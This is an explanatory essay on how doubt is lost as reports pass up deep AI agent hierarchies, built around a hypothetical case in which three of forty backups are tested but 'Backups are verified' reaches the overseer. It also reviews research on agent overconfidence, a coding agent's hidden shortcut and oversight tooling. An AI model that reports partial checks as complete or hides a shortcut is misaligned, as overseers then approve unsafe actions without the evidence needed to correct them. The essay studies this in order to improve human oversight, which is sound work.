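# Human oversight of deep AI agent hierarchies when doubt is filtered out below the top

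## What a person at the top of an agent hierarchy sees

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, reading files and web pages, and choosing its next step from the results. In an agent hierarchy, one agent delegates parts of its task to others, which may delegate again. The overseer, the person who supervises the system and answers for what it does, usually deals only with the agent at the top. Human oversight of the whole system therefore depends on what the lower layers pass up, which is mostly conclusions. An agent three layers down may notice a weakness and even write it down, yet the overseer may still approve a result that doesn't mention it. This can happen even when every agent reports honestly, so it is a separate problem from agents deliberately deceiving their supervisors.

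The orchestrator is the top-level agent, which takes the person's request, delegates parts of it and reports back. A subagent is an agent started by another agent to do part of a task. Depth is the number of subagent layers below the orchestrator, and fan-out is the number of subagents that report to one agent. A hand-off happens when one agent passes a task or result to another, or when the orchestrator passes one to the overseer.

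Even a small depth and fan-out produce a large system. With a depth of three and a fan-out of four, the orchestrator has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents below it. A finding from the lowest level goes through four hand-offs before it reaches the overseer, who reads one reply.

### Why designers split the work

The main reason is that a model can use only a limited amount of text well. Everything an agent has read and written in a session sits in its context window, the text the model takes into account when it produces its next words. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, describes two ways a long session goes wrong. Useful information gets buried under test logs and command output ("context pollution"), and the model's performance falls as less relevant detail fills the conversation ("context rot"). The guide recommends keeping the main agent on requirements, decisions and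 final outputs, while subagents do the noisy work outside the main conversation and send back summaries instead of raw output.

Anthropic similarly advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to use a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that they won't need again. Subagents can also work in parallel, which saves time and lets a system take on jobs too large for one context. OpenAI gives the example of analyzing a document of several million tokens (the word fragments that models read). A designer can also give a subagent a cheaper model, or withhold the tools it would need to change files.

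Designers intend some detail to be lost on the way up. A hierarchy that sent all its evidence to the top would fill the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out. Anthropic warns that many subagents returning detailed results can have this effect. But someone has to judge what the orchestrator "won't need again" before the work is done, when nobody knows yet which log lines will matter.

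### The path up and down in Claude Code

Information is first lost when the orchestrator delegates a task. A subagent in Claude Code normally begins with a fresh context, without the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has read. It works from a message in which the orchestrator summarizes the task. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. A subagent may therefore not know what its result is for. If it is told to test some backups, it can't tell whether a person will switch off the old servers based on the result, unless the orchestrator mentioned it.

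A subagent's searches and command output stay in its own context, and only its final report goes to the agent that started it. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default down to three layers. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts one verifier for each problem it finds. In an interactive terminal session, the reviewer waits for its verifiers and returns only a single summary for the whole group. The orchestrator then writes its own answer to the user, which adds another hand-off. But when a script or another program runs Claude Code, a nested subagent working in the background reports straight to the main conversation if it outlasts the agent that started it.

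Claude Code attaches some warnings automatically. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, the software marks the output as partial. When a server error cuts off a subagent that the orchestrator is waiting for, the orchestrator receives whatever text the subagent had produced, with a note that it didn't finish. The software also scans final reports for text that looks like planted instructions. None of these checks test whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If a subagent tests three of forty items and then stops on its own, the checks treat its run as complete, and the number tested appears in the report only if the subagent includes it.

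Most subagents also can't take a doubt straight to the person. In Claude Code, no subagent except a fork has the tool for asking the user a question. Requests for permission to run a command do reach the user directly from any layer, but they concern an action, not the strength of a finding. While agents run, a panel in the terminal displays them as a tree, and the user can open a row to follow that agent's work. The row of a subagent that succeeds disappears as soon as it finishes. A user who already suspects that the detail matters can look for it there, but the ordinary reply gives little reason for suspicion.

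### Uncertainty absorption

Human organizations had this problem long before software did. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon, two founders of modern organization theory, called it uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and then passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. They added that the recipient can then hardly judge whether the inferences are correct. Without the evidence, the recipient can only rely on their opinion of the sender.

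The definition is about more than length. An agent that reports "the backups are fine" has drawn the inference for the reader. If it had forwarded the last twenty lines of the log instead, it would still have shortened the evidence, but the reader could disagree about what those lines mean.

The person who gets such a message must decide how much weight to give it. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) examines a similar case, in which an expert gives an opinion to someone else who must make a decision. In that paper, a recipient who reasons by Bayes' rule treats the fact that the expert gave the opinion as new information, rather than simply adopting the opinion, and asks how likely the expert was to give it if the claim were true and if it were false. A recipient who doesn't know the expert's methods can answer only vaguely, so an opinion needs a good deal of supporting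 information before it should have a strong effect.

Suppose an overseer thinks a system is 80 percent likely to be ready for some step, and the orchestrator reports that it is ready. If the orchestrator would report "ready" 95 percent of the time when the system is ready and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, the overseer's confidence should rise to about 99 percent. If it would report "ready" 70 percent of the time when the system isn't, rather than 5 percent, the overseer's confidence should rise only to about 84 percent. The two cases differ in how the orchestrator came to report "ready", but uncertainty absorption hides that difference from the overseer, who reads the same word in both.

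### A worked example: forty backups

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to move 40 databases to new servers, and the overseer asks an orchestrator whether the migration is ready to go ahead. The company's engineers will need the backups if the move goes wrong, so the backups have to be checked. The orchestrator delegates, and the job of checking them passes down three layers to a leaf agent, which has no subagents of its own. The leaf agent restores 3 of the 40 backups to a test machine. All three restores finish, one with a warning. The answer then passes back up the hierarchy.

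| Who reports | What the report contains | What drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf agent, to the layer above | 3 of 40 backups restored, one with a warning | The text of the warning, the restore logs, how the agent picked the three |
| Second-layer agent, to the layer above | Sampled backups restore | The numbers 3 and 40, and the warning |
| First-layer agent, to the orchestrator | Backups are verified | The word "sampled", the last hint that most backups went untested |
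| Orchestrator, to the overseer | The migration is ready | Any mention of backups |

No agent lied, and the leaf agent's count was accurate. The second-layer agent's sentence was true, since the sampled backups did restore, and it would pass a check that tested each report only for falsehoods. The first-layer agent went further by writing "Backups are verified," which suggests that all 40 were. The message it had received did not support that, but the agent had asked for a check of the backups and heard of no failure, and engineers use "verified" loosely. The orchestrator had a list of perhaps a dozen preconditions, each of which an agent had reported as met.

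Two things went wrong along the way, and fixing one might not fix the other. The warning was left out, and a statement about a sample of three became a statement about forty. The second error happened at a layer that had never seen the number three. By then, more careful wording could have helped only partly. The first-layer agent could have kept the word "sampled", but it could not have restored the count without asking the agent below.

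Political scientists have modelled something similar with human staff. In *The Processing and Aggregation of Information Within Organizational Structures* (Kim, 1992), field agents report how probable some event is, managers combine and simplify the reports, and the top manager makes a forecast. Different structures deliver different information to the top manager, even under a rule for weighting reports that makes honesty the field agents' best strategy. This is a mathematical model, not a study of real offices, but it supports the reading of the backup case given here, that the arrangement of the layers can shape the answer even when everyone acts in good faith. Kim's agents report probabilities, so every message includes some measure of doubt, whereas the agents in the table report in prose and can leave it out.

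### The degree of doubt, its reason and the evidence

The overseer who reads "the migration is ready" lacks several things at once, and it helps to keep them apart.

One is the degree of doubt, or how likely the claim is to be wrong. The leaf agent's count gave most of the information needed to estimate this. Suppose ten of the 40 backups were unusable. Three backups picked at random would still all restore about 41 percent of the time, so three successes are weak evidence that the rest are sound, even if the warning was harmless. A reader needs the numbers 3 and 40 to do this calculation, and "sampled backups restore" omits both.

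If an orchestrator reported moderate confidence that the migration is ready, the overseer would learn the degree of doubt but not the reason for it, which here is that the test covered few backups and one of them produced a warning. The overseer would not know whether the worry concerned the backups, which protect the company from permanent loss of data, or the speed of the new network, where a problem would mean a slow afternoon for somebody. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* draws a related distinction between direct uncertainty about a fact, which a probability or a range can express, and indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence. A single confidence figure does not separate the two, since "eighty percent" might rest on 40 careful tests with mixed results or on a guess.

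The last item is the evidence that would settle the matter. For the warning, that is its text, which might reveal a harmless difference between software versions or a missing table. For the untested backups, it is 37 more restores. Without this evidence, a reader who knows the degree of doubt and the reason for it may still be unable to resolve it. A reply can also supply too much evidence, by linking to thousands of lines of log with no indication of where to look. Pointing to the relevant lines is an easy partial remedy. In OpenAI's sample request for a code review, the user tells Codex to summarize its subagents' findings with file references, so that a reader can go from a claim to the lines of code behind it.

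The overseer's options depend on whether they know the degree of doubt, the reason for it, and the evidence behind it. An overseer who knows only the degree can go ahead or refuse. One who also knows the reason can ask for a particular check, and one who has the evidence as well may not need to ask anyone.

Designers of agent systems rely on approval gates and audit trails to keep a person in charge. An approval gate stops the system until a person permits an action or accepts a result. In the example, the gate comes just before the orchestrator starts the migration. In Claude Code, it is often a permission prompt, which names the subagent when the request comes from one running in the background. An audit trail is the stored record of what each agent read, did and reported. Claude Code keeps a separate transcript for every subagent and deletes it after 30 days by default.

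At the gate, the overseer sees the sentence "the migration is ready" and a button. An overseer who opens the audit trail finds the leaf agent's count and, if the agent's tools captured it, the text of the warning. The trail cannot contain the results of the 37 restores, because no agent ran them. To get those results, the overseer would have to tell the agents to run the restores, and the orchestrator's reply gives no reason to do so.

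## The view that approval from the top is mostly a formality

On one view, the overseer who approves the migration is typical of people at the top of deep agent hierarchies, who confirm what the layers below have already settled. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) state this view most clearly in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which argues that developers and deployers currently set agents up in ways that wear down the oversight they rely on.

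### Seeing into the loop

The argument for this view starts with why a person has to judge an agent's work as it happens. An agent can delete files or move money, and some of its mistakes are irreversible. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, because the agent chooses its own steps. Reviewing the finished output also misses errors.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an error that a review of the output would have missed. A biology lab asked a coding agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the numbers fell within the lab's tolerance. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the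 agent had produced the numbers.

Mitchell and colleagues then argue that few people could do the job current systems give the overseer. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. Permission requests come so often that people stop reading them closely. The material they would need is long, arrives quickly and is spread across several places. Passi and Singh give the example of a five-agent system that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. People also tend to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong (automation bias). Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

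An overseer in a hierarchy needs to be able to check claims independently. An overseer who wonders about the backups can ask the orchestrator, but the orchestrator has only the sentence "Backups are verified". For an independent check, the overseer could read the restore log or run a test restore.

The next step in the argument is that reviewers become less able to judge the work over time. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who supervise agents. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer has less first-hand command of the work as AI does more of it.

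Finally, the decline may reinforce itself. Developers train models on human feedback and often treat approval as a sign of success. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training may produce more confident summaries. In a hierarchy, that would discourage hedges (wording that marks a claim as uncertain, partial or conditional), since hedges lead to questions and delay approval. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't measured it.

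They review other people's research and report no experiment of their own. Their evidence of skill loss comes partly from developers' own accounts and from early studies of people using chatbots, so it is hard to say how fast people who oversee agents lose their skills. The claim about access is better supported, because anyone can look at an approval screen and see what it leaves out.

### Remedies and objections

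Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments. An overseer might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about which assumption the approval depends on. Developers could also limit approval requests to decisions that need human judgment, group related actions for review, and leave routine properties to automatic checks.

Organizations that deploy agents would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them practice the work without AI. They would give oversight to someone with the expertise to do it who doesn't benefit from approving the work. They could also plant known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, and watch for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems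 that reduce their reliance on AI.

Most of these measures keep the overseer alert, but an alert overseer would still read "the migration is ready" without learning that an agent had tested only three backups. The question about assumptions might help if it led the overseer to ask about the backups. Their proposal to compare agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions might also help. In the backup example, that comparison would have shown that the agent restored only three backups.

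Mitchell and colleagues also argue against the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They answer those who expect better-aligned models to make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that training on human preferences won't fix oversight while people prefer confident, agreeable output. The backup example suggests a simpler reply, since every agent in it was honest and trying to help.

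The objection that better tools will solve the problem is harder to dismiss, and people who see approval as mostly a formality partly accept it. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely read them closely, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. This is a good answer to proposals to show the overseer more logs. It is less convincing against a single line beside the approval button that reads "3 of 40 backups tested", which even a tired person could take in. However, the count has to reach the top before any interface can display it.

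### Why the overseer can't tell which results to check

Lost doubt would be a problem even if the overseer never got tired and had no biases. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason in general form. An agent may strongly prefer the option it chooses, or only just prefer it. Suppose it has to pick one of three search queries, and gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. It sends the first query both times, and the recipient sees the same words.

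In symbols, let π₁ and π₂ be the two states of knowledge, and let Φ be the step that turns a state into a report. Then

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) = y.

If the recipient estimates the report's reliability from the report alone, the estimate g(y) must be the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues call this effect "confidence laundering", because a shaky decision looks firm to the next agent.

In the backup example, a leaf agent that restored all 40 backups and one that restored three could both lead to the report "Backups are verified". Extra layers can only make this worse, because two reports that differ at one layer may become identical at the next, and no agent working only from the reports can then tell the two cases apart.

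Good calibration doesn't solve this. An overseer is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the results they give a 90 percent chance turn out to be sound. An overseer who followed up enough past results could learn how often those marked "verified" are sound, and trust the label to that degree. Their confidence would be right on average, but they still couldn't tell which of today's results are weak.

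A general theorem also supports the worry. As *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) summarizes it, a network of agents that brings in no new information can't beat one ideal decision maker who has everything the network had. However, the ideal decision maker can use any amount of text without losing accuracy, and neither people nor current models can. The paper's own model, in which errors increase as text piles up, correctly predicted that agents passing on summaries would beat a single agent at reconciling ledgers in 20, 50 and 100 steps. So hand-offs can lose valuable information even when it would be a mistake for the overseer to read everything.

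### What hidden doubt costs

An illustrative calculation puts a price on the loss. In 80 percent of cases the leaf agent is 99 percent sure of its result, and in the other 20 percent it is 60 percent sure. Its confidence is accurate in both. Every result reaches the overseer as "verified". The chance that a verified result is sound is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.912,

or 91.2 percent, which leaves 8.8 percent faulty. Approving a faulty result costs 20 units. A check costs 1 unit and always finds the fault in time.

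| What the overseer does | Calculation | Average cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.088 × 20 | 1.76 |
| Checks everything | 1 | 1.00 |
| Checks only the doubtful results | 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.01 × 20 | 0.36 |

If a check counts as a loss of 1 and a missed fault as a loss of 20, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 5 percent. Confident results have a 1 percent chance of a fault and doubtful ones 40 percent, so an overseer who could tell them apart would check only the doubtful ones, for an average loss of 0.36 per result. When all the results are marked "verified", each has an 8.8 percent chance of a fault as far as the overseer can tell. A well-calibrated overseer would then check everything, for a loss of 1.00 per result, which is 0.64 more than if the doubt were visible. Four in five of those checks go to results with only a 1 percent chance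 of a fault.

Few overseers would check everything, since they delegated the work to avoid doing it themselves. An overseer who treats every report as 99 percent certain sees no need for checks and expects to lose 0.20 per result, but actually loses 1.76, almost nine times as much. The overseer may be slow to learn of the mistake from experience, because more than nine in ten approvals turn out fine.

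Neither an overseer who checks everything nor one who approves everything is judging the particular result in front of them. The first repeats part of the agents' work, and the second only adds a delay.

### Who made the judgment

Economists have studied the same situation among people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Her favorite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favorite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect to gain

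EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the superior is informed, she picks the project herself. If she isn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. An overloaded superior is rarely informed (E is close to zero), so the choice of project depends almost entirely on what the subordinate knows and wants. She still has formal authority, but her best choice is to rubber-stamp the proposal.

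Aghion and Tirole's model fits agent hierarchies, except that its subordinate learns either everything or nothing, and admits when it has learned nothing. If the subordinate's and superior's interests match exactly (α = 1), the superior loses nothing by accepting the proposal. The agents in the backup example had partial knowledge but reported it as if it were complete, so their overseer can lose a great deal by accepting, even though everyone wants the same thing.

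An agent that changes "60 percent sure" to "verified" has in effect decided that the remaining doubt isn't worth checking. Whether that's right depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do. The overseer probably knows that better than a subagent does, but can't decide whether to check because the report no longer mentions the doubt.

The overseer still answers for the outcome, and in some settings has a legal duty of oversight. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they were badly placed to prevent. They call oversight "nominal" when it gives someone a pause button or an approval prompt without the visibility or control to use it well. If the migration failed, the record would correctly show that the overseer approved it, but it would be much harder to find out who had judged three restores to be enough.

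The overseer still has some responsibility. Someone who knows that reports tend to arrive without counts can ask for the counts before the work begins. But Passi and Singh also want builders to make it easier to trace a final output to the work behind it, and organizations to give overseers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

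The calculation assumes that a wrong approval is much worse than the effort of a check, but not so much worse that the overseer should check everything. If a wrong approval meant a loss of 2 units instead of 20, even the doubtful results wouldn't be worth checking, while at 200 units even the confident ones would be. With these probabilities, knowing about the doubt changes the best decision only when a wrong approval is between 2.5 and 100 times as bad as having to make a check. Plenty of delegated work falls below that range, such as a summary that someone can correct in a minute. Approval is a formality for that work too, but it does little harm.

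The quality of the check also matters. If it found only half the faults, checking everything would lead to an average loss of 1.88, more than approving everything. Checking only the doubtful results would still be the best policy, with an average loss of 1.16. A check of the output alone, as in the fruit fly case, may find only half the faults or even fewer.

The weakest assumption is that the leaf agent registers its doubt correctly. If it expressed doubt about a random fifth of its results, checking only those would cost 1.61, so the overseer would do better to check everything. Selective checking is better only if the doubtful fifth contains more than about 55 percent of the faults.

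The evidence on whether agents can manage this is mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model to estimate the probability that each solution worked. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 percent, but only 35 percent of the solutions worked. The estimates also barely separated working solutions from failed ones, so lowering them all by the same amount would not fix the problem. A working solution got a higher estimate than a failed one only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Telling the second agent to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic, and for two of the three models it also seemed to make them better at separating working solutions from failed ones. The models date from around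 the start of 2026, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

Two other studies suggest that it depends on the kind of work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators marked every step of 2,620 agent runs as correct or incorrect. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because their environment gave them rich feedback, while agents operating a computer noticed errors and stayed stuck. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on difficult research questions. When an agent finished, its stated confidence ranked a correct run above a failed one about 85 percent of the time. Halfway through, none of the signals tested averaged better than 60 percent. The 85 percent figure is the relevant one for hand-offs, because a subagent reports when it finishes.

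Training can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched how its attempts turned out. In a simulated household environment, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The model mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task.

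In the backup example, though, the leaf agent's count and the warning would be useful to the overseer even if the agent had no idea how confident to be.

An overseer may also need facts even when the confidence figures are accurate. The calculation has only one leaf agent, and its percentage is all the overseer needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example with two agents. One knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and the other knows which type the company delivered. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent, and combining these estimates adds no information. If the agents share the connector types, they can tell whether the two match. On 60 test cases involving connectors and other specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60. An orchestrator that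 collects only percentages from its subagents could lose information in the same way.

Finally, the argument assumes that no agent below the overseer acts on a doubt before it disappears from the reports. If the second-layer agent had every doubtful result checked before reporting "verified", the overseer could approve everything without reading it, and the average cost would be 0.36. The assumption holds in the backup example, where no agent ordered the other 37 restores.

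## The view that filtered reports make supervision possible

On the opposing view, the purpose of delegation is to let agents settle doubts before they report, so that the overseer doesn't have to hear about them. A hierarchy that passed everything up would give its overseer more than one person could read. At 240 words a minute, the 7,230 words in Passi and Singh's five-agent example would take half an hour to read. People who hold this view accept that reports lose information, but they want to control which information is lost, and they think human organizations offer some guidance on how to do that.

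### Why organizations absorb uncertainty

March and Simon treated uncertainty absorption as a normal part of organizational life, and their reasons, the most obvious of which is limited attention, apply to agents too. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs assumes that decision makers have limited time and can consider only so many issues at once and absorb only so much data about each. Global Problem Solving's *Axiom 6* (1999) cites a trade-off that Downs drew from this, that the longer the average message is, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. An overseer with half an hour can read about 7,200 words. That allows about 86 words from each of the 84 subagents in a hierarchy with a depth of three and a fan-out of four, or 1,800 from each of the four subagents directly below the orchestrator.

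Another reason to filter reports is that the agent doing the work may be better able to judge a warning than the overseer is. The agent that restored a backup has the log and may have instructions for that database software. If the log contains a warning about text sorting, the agent may be able to tell whether it matters, while an overseer who manages a sales department probably can't.

March and Simon's other reason is coordination, which requires different parts of an organization to act on a shared premise. A company's purchasing and production departments should work from the same sales forecast, even a poor one, because otherwise purchasing may order parts for goods that production doesn't plan to make. Similarly, if every subagent in the migration weighed the backup evidence for itself, one might schedule the move while another waited for more tests.

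These are good reasons for filtering, but none of them requires losing the information that was lost in the backup example. "3 of 40 backups tested" takes little attention to read. The leaf agent's knowledge of databases qualifies it to interpret the warning, but not to decide how much risk of losing data the company should accept. That decision depends on values, and *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes Simon as interested in how organizations bring both facts and values into a decision. The subagents could also have planned on the shared premise that the backups work while labeling it an assumption.

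People drop such details without meaning to mislead. In Deimen and Szalay's *Information and Communication in Organizations*, individuals who see information draw inferences from it and keep only what is relevant to themselves. A subagent that doesn't know how its result will be used will probably do the same.

### Supervising goals and conflicts

In the modern form of this view, the overseer's job is to set goals, settle conflicts between them and deal with exceptions, rather than to read reports. Exceptions are results that meet some condition for needing a person's attention, and the agents handle everything else.

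*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system built on this plan. The paper cites research on robot swarms, in which the effort of directing separate groups grows at least in proportion to their number, and concludes that a person should supervise one orchestrator and focus on strategy. The system separates goals from tasks. A confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks. Users mostly care about the goal, so OrchVis hides the tasks unless something goes wrong or the user asks to see them.

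In Zhou's example, a user describes a trip to San Francisco. A component called the goal parser turns the description into a hierarchy of goals, with flight, hotel and itinerary at the top. It gives each goal conditions that software can check, such as a maximum price. The user can edit the goals and conditions before any work begins. The orchestrator then assigns tasks to subagents by comparing what each task needs with a record of each subagent's tools and past performance.

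As the subagents work, a verifier compares their results with the conditions. Some conditions are hard, meaning that the result must meet them, and others are soft preferences. For each subgoal the verifier reports whether the agents have achieved it, along with a score:

S = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions),

where λ sets the weight of the preferences. The score can mislead on its own. With λ at 0.5, a plan that meets three of four hard conditions and every preference scores 1.25, while a plan that meets all four hard conditions and no preferences scores 1. The separate report of whether the agents achieved the subgoal is therefore more useful to an overseer.

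When results clash, OrchVis highlights the goals involved. In the example, the outbound flight conflicts with an evening show. A panel shows the goals above the tasks and tool calls that serve them. The system summarizes the problem and suggests repairs, predicting how each would affect progress, risk and cost. The user can accept a repair or have the system generate other plans. Meanwhile, the orchestrator pauses only the affected branches.

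For the backup example, the most promising feature is that the person agrees on what counts as success before the agents start. Suppose the goal has 40 hard conditions, one for each backup that must restore without a warning. The leaf agent's work meets two of them, so the hard part of the score is 0.05 and the goal is plainly unfinished. But if the goal has the single condition "backups verified", the same work could score 1. OrchVis uses a language model to convert text evidence into a form that the verifier can check, and given the report "Backups are verified", that model could mark the condition as met. OrchVis displays only the top-level goals at first, so an overseer might never see which set of conditions the parser had written.

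Conflict detection wouldn't have helped either, because the reports in the backup example all agreed. Nothing would have contradicted them until someone needed the untested backup.

Zhou reports no evaluation of OrchVis and leaves benchmark tests and user studies to future work. The paper therefore supports the claim that someone can design such an interface, but not that overseers who use it make better decisions.

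*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a related system that draws the agents' plan as an editable graph. Each box is a subtask, with its inputs, outputs and logs, and the user can change the plan by hand or by describing the change in words. Thirteen people from an industry research lab each repaired eight plans, many with errors, using the full system for half and a version with only basic editing tools for the rest. They produced slightly better plans with the basic tools, but the full system reduced mental effort. Both versions displayed the plan, so the comparison doesn't measure how much seeing it helped.

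Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan thoroughly before running it, which is encouraging for supervising at the start. But they grew tired, and later in their sessions they accepted plausible results they would have checked earlier.

He and colleagues also tested how well a model carries out a correction, using math problems where the plan lacked a step. When the model saw and rewrote the whole plan, the repaired plan gave the right answer 86 percent of the time. When it saw and rewrote only the part that needed fixing, the figure was 13 percent. When it saw the whole plan but rewrote only that part, the figure was 38 percent. An overseer can therefore spot the right problem and still get a bad repair if the agent making the repair sees too little of the plan.

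### How human organizations check their reports

In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) held that officials distort what they pass upward, that the distortions often accumulate with each level, and that people at the top may get an overly optimistic picture colored by their own preconceptions. He also thought that every large bureau needs a hierarchy, so he discussed four ways to limit the damage: using several sources, bypassing layers, discounting for known bias, and sending messages that resist distortion.

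Downs's theory relies heavily on self-interest, such as the wish for promotion, which agents don't have in the same form. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, find useful parallels between agent systems and companies, but they note that an agent's incentives come from a reward function instead of an employment contract. Some of Downs's argument still applies to agents because it doesn't depend on ambition. As Global Problem Solving summarizes it, information that passes through many officials ends up seriously distorted if each merely condenses it a little.

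A top official who hears about the same event through separate channels can compare the accounts. Downs conceded that such redundancy looks inefficient, but considered it necessary. It is much cheaper with agents, because an orchestrator can run the same check again with a fresh subagent. But copies of one model may make the same errors. Suppose a reviewing agent misses 10 percent of faults. If two reviewers erred independently, both would miss only 1 percent. If instead half of each reviewer's misses came from a blind spot that every copy has, and the rest were independent, two copies would both miss about 5.3 percent of faults, and a hundred copies would still miss 5 percent.

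A second source that uses a different model might help, and one that uses a different method probably would. For the backups, a short script could count completed restores without a language model's habits of phrasing. The second source has to start from the evidence, because a reviewer that only checks whether the final report agrees with the sentence "Backups are verified" adds no evidence that they were.

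If the software keeps full records, the overseer of an agent hierarchy can bypass the layers in between and open a leaf agent's report directly, without offending any managers. A company president may also phone an engineer several levels down, but in most firms this is awkward, and even an ordinary question takes effort. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* points out that clearing up a misunderstanding takes more effort when the person deciding has no direct contact with the experts.

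The overseer still has to choose which reports to open. If one of 64 agents at the lowest level submits a report with a problem, reading five reports at random gives about an 8 percent chance of including it. If 16 of the 64 reports have the same problem, the chance of finding at least one is about 78 percent. Occasionally reading a few of these reports directly is therefore much more likely to reveal a common habit, such as testing three items and reporting on forty, than a single bad result.

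**Discounting for known bias.** An official who knows that a department always exaggerates can adjust its figures. *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators* (Webb, 1969), a paper on how officials read military and political data, makes the similar point that people can counter systematic errors to the extent that they know about them. Supervisors of human staff often don't know how the reports they receive are biased. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* reviews studies of whether ambitious employees send less accurate reports to their superiors. Some found that they do, while others found that ambition matters little.

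Agents should be easier to measure, since a developer can run the same model on hundreds of tasks with known answers and count how often results marked "verified" are wrong. That measurement may no longer hold when the developer changes the model or its instructions. Discounting also corrects only the average, as good calibration does, and doesn't show which results are weak. If several layers each apply a discount without disclosing it, the overseer can't tell how much correction the report already includes.

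Officials can make messages resist distortion by agreeing in advance on figures or codes that pass through the middle layers unchanged. This remedy may suit agents best, because software can enforce it. The leaf agent would enter the number of backups tested and the total, and the program would copy "3 of 40" to the overseer's screen without letting any model rewrite it. However, a designer must decide beforehand which fields to include, and a count cannot convey an unexpected warning. A report of "40 of 40" would also be accurate but misleading if the agent had only checked that 40 backup files existed.

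Downs also observed that an attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another. A set of reviewing agents can grow into a second hierarchy, whose reports someone must also condense.

### Whether the right exceptions reach the overseer

The most serious objection to supervision by exception is that the overseer depends on some agent or rule to recognize exceptions, and recognizing them is the difficult part. In the backup example, the agents that dropped the count and the warning would also have had to raise the exception, and they saw nothing exceptional.

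Each added layer makes an exception less likely to reach the overseer if exceptions travel the same path as ordinary reports. Suppose a leaf agent flags a problem and each hand-off preserves the flag 90 percent of the time. After four hand-offs, the chance that the flag reaches the overseer is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

Raising more exceptions can overwhelm the overseer. *Organization Design* connects an organization's form to the uncertainty of its tasks, building on Simon's work on the limits of thought. Referring exceptions upward works well for routine tasks, which produce few of them. On unfamiliar work, an overseer may receive so many that they stop reading them. Webb quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that official surprise includes the alarm that fails, but also "the alarm that has gone off so often it has been disconnected". Schelling also warned that planners tend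 to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable, and people who write rules for exceptions can make the same mistake.

Defenders of the view reply that these are problems of design and testing, and this answers much of the objection. A program can send an exception straight to the overseer, which avoids losing information at each hand-off. A rule can require an exception whenever a check covers only some of the items, whether or not any agent thinks it matters, and such a rule would have caught the problem with the backups.

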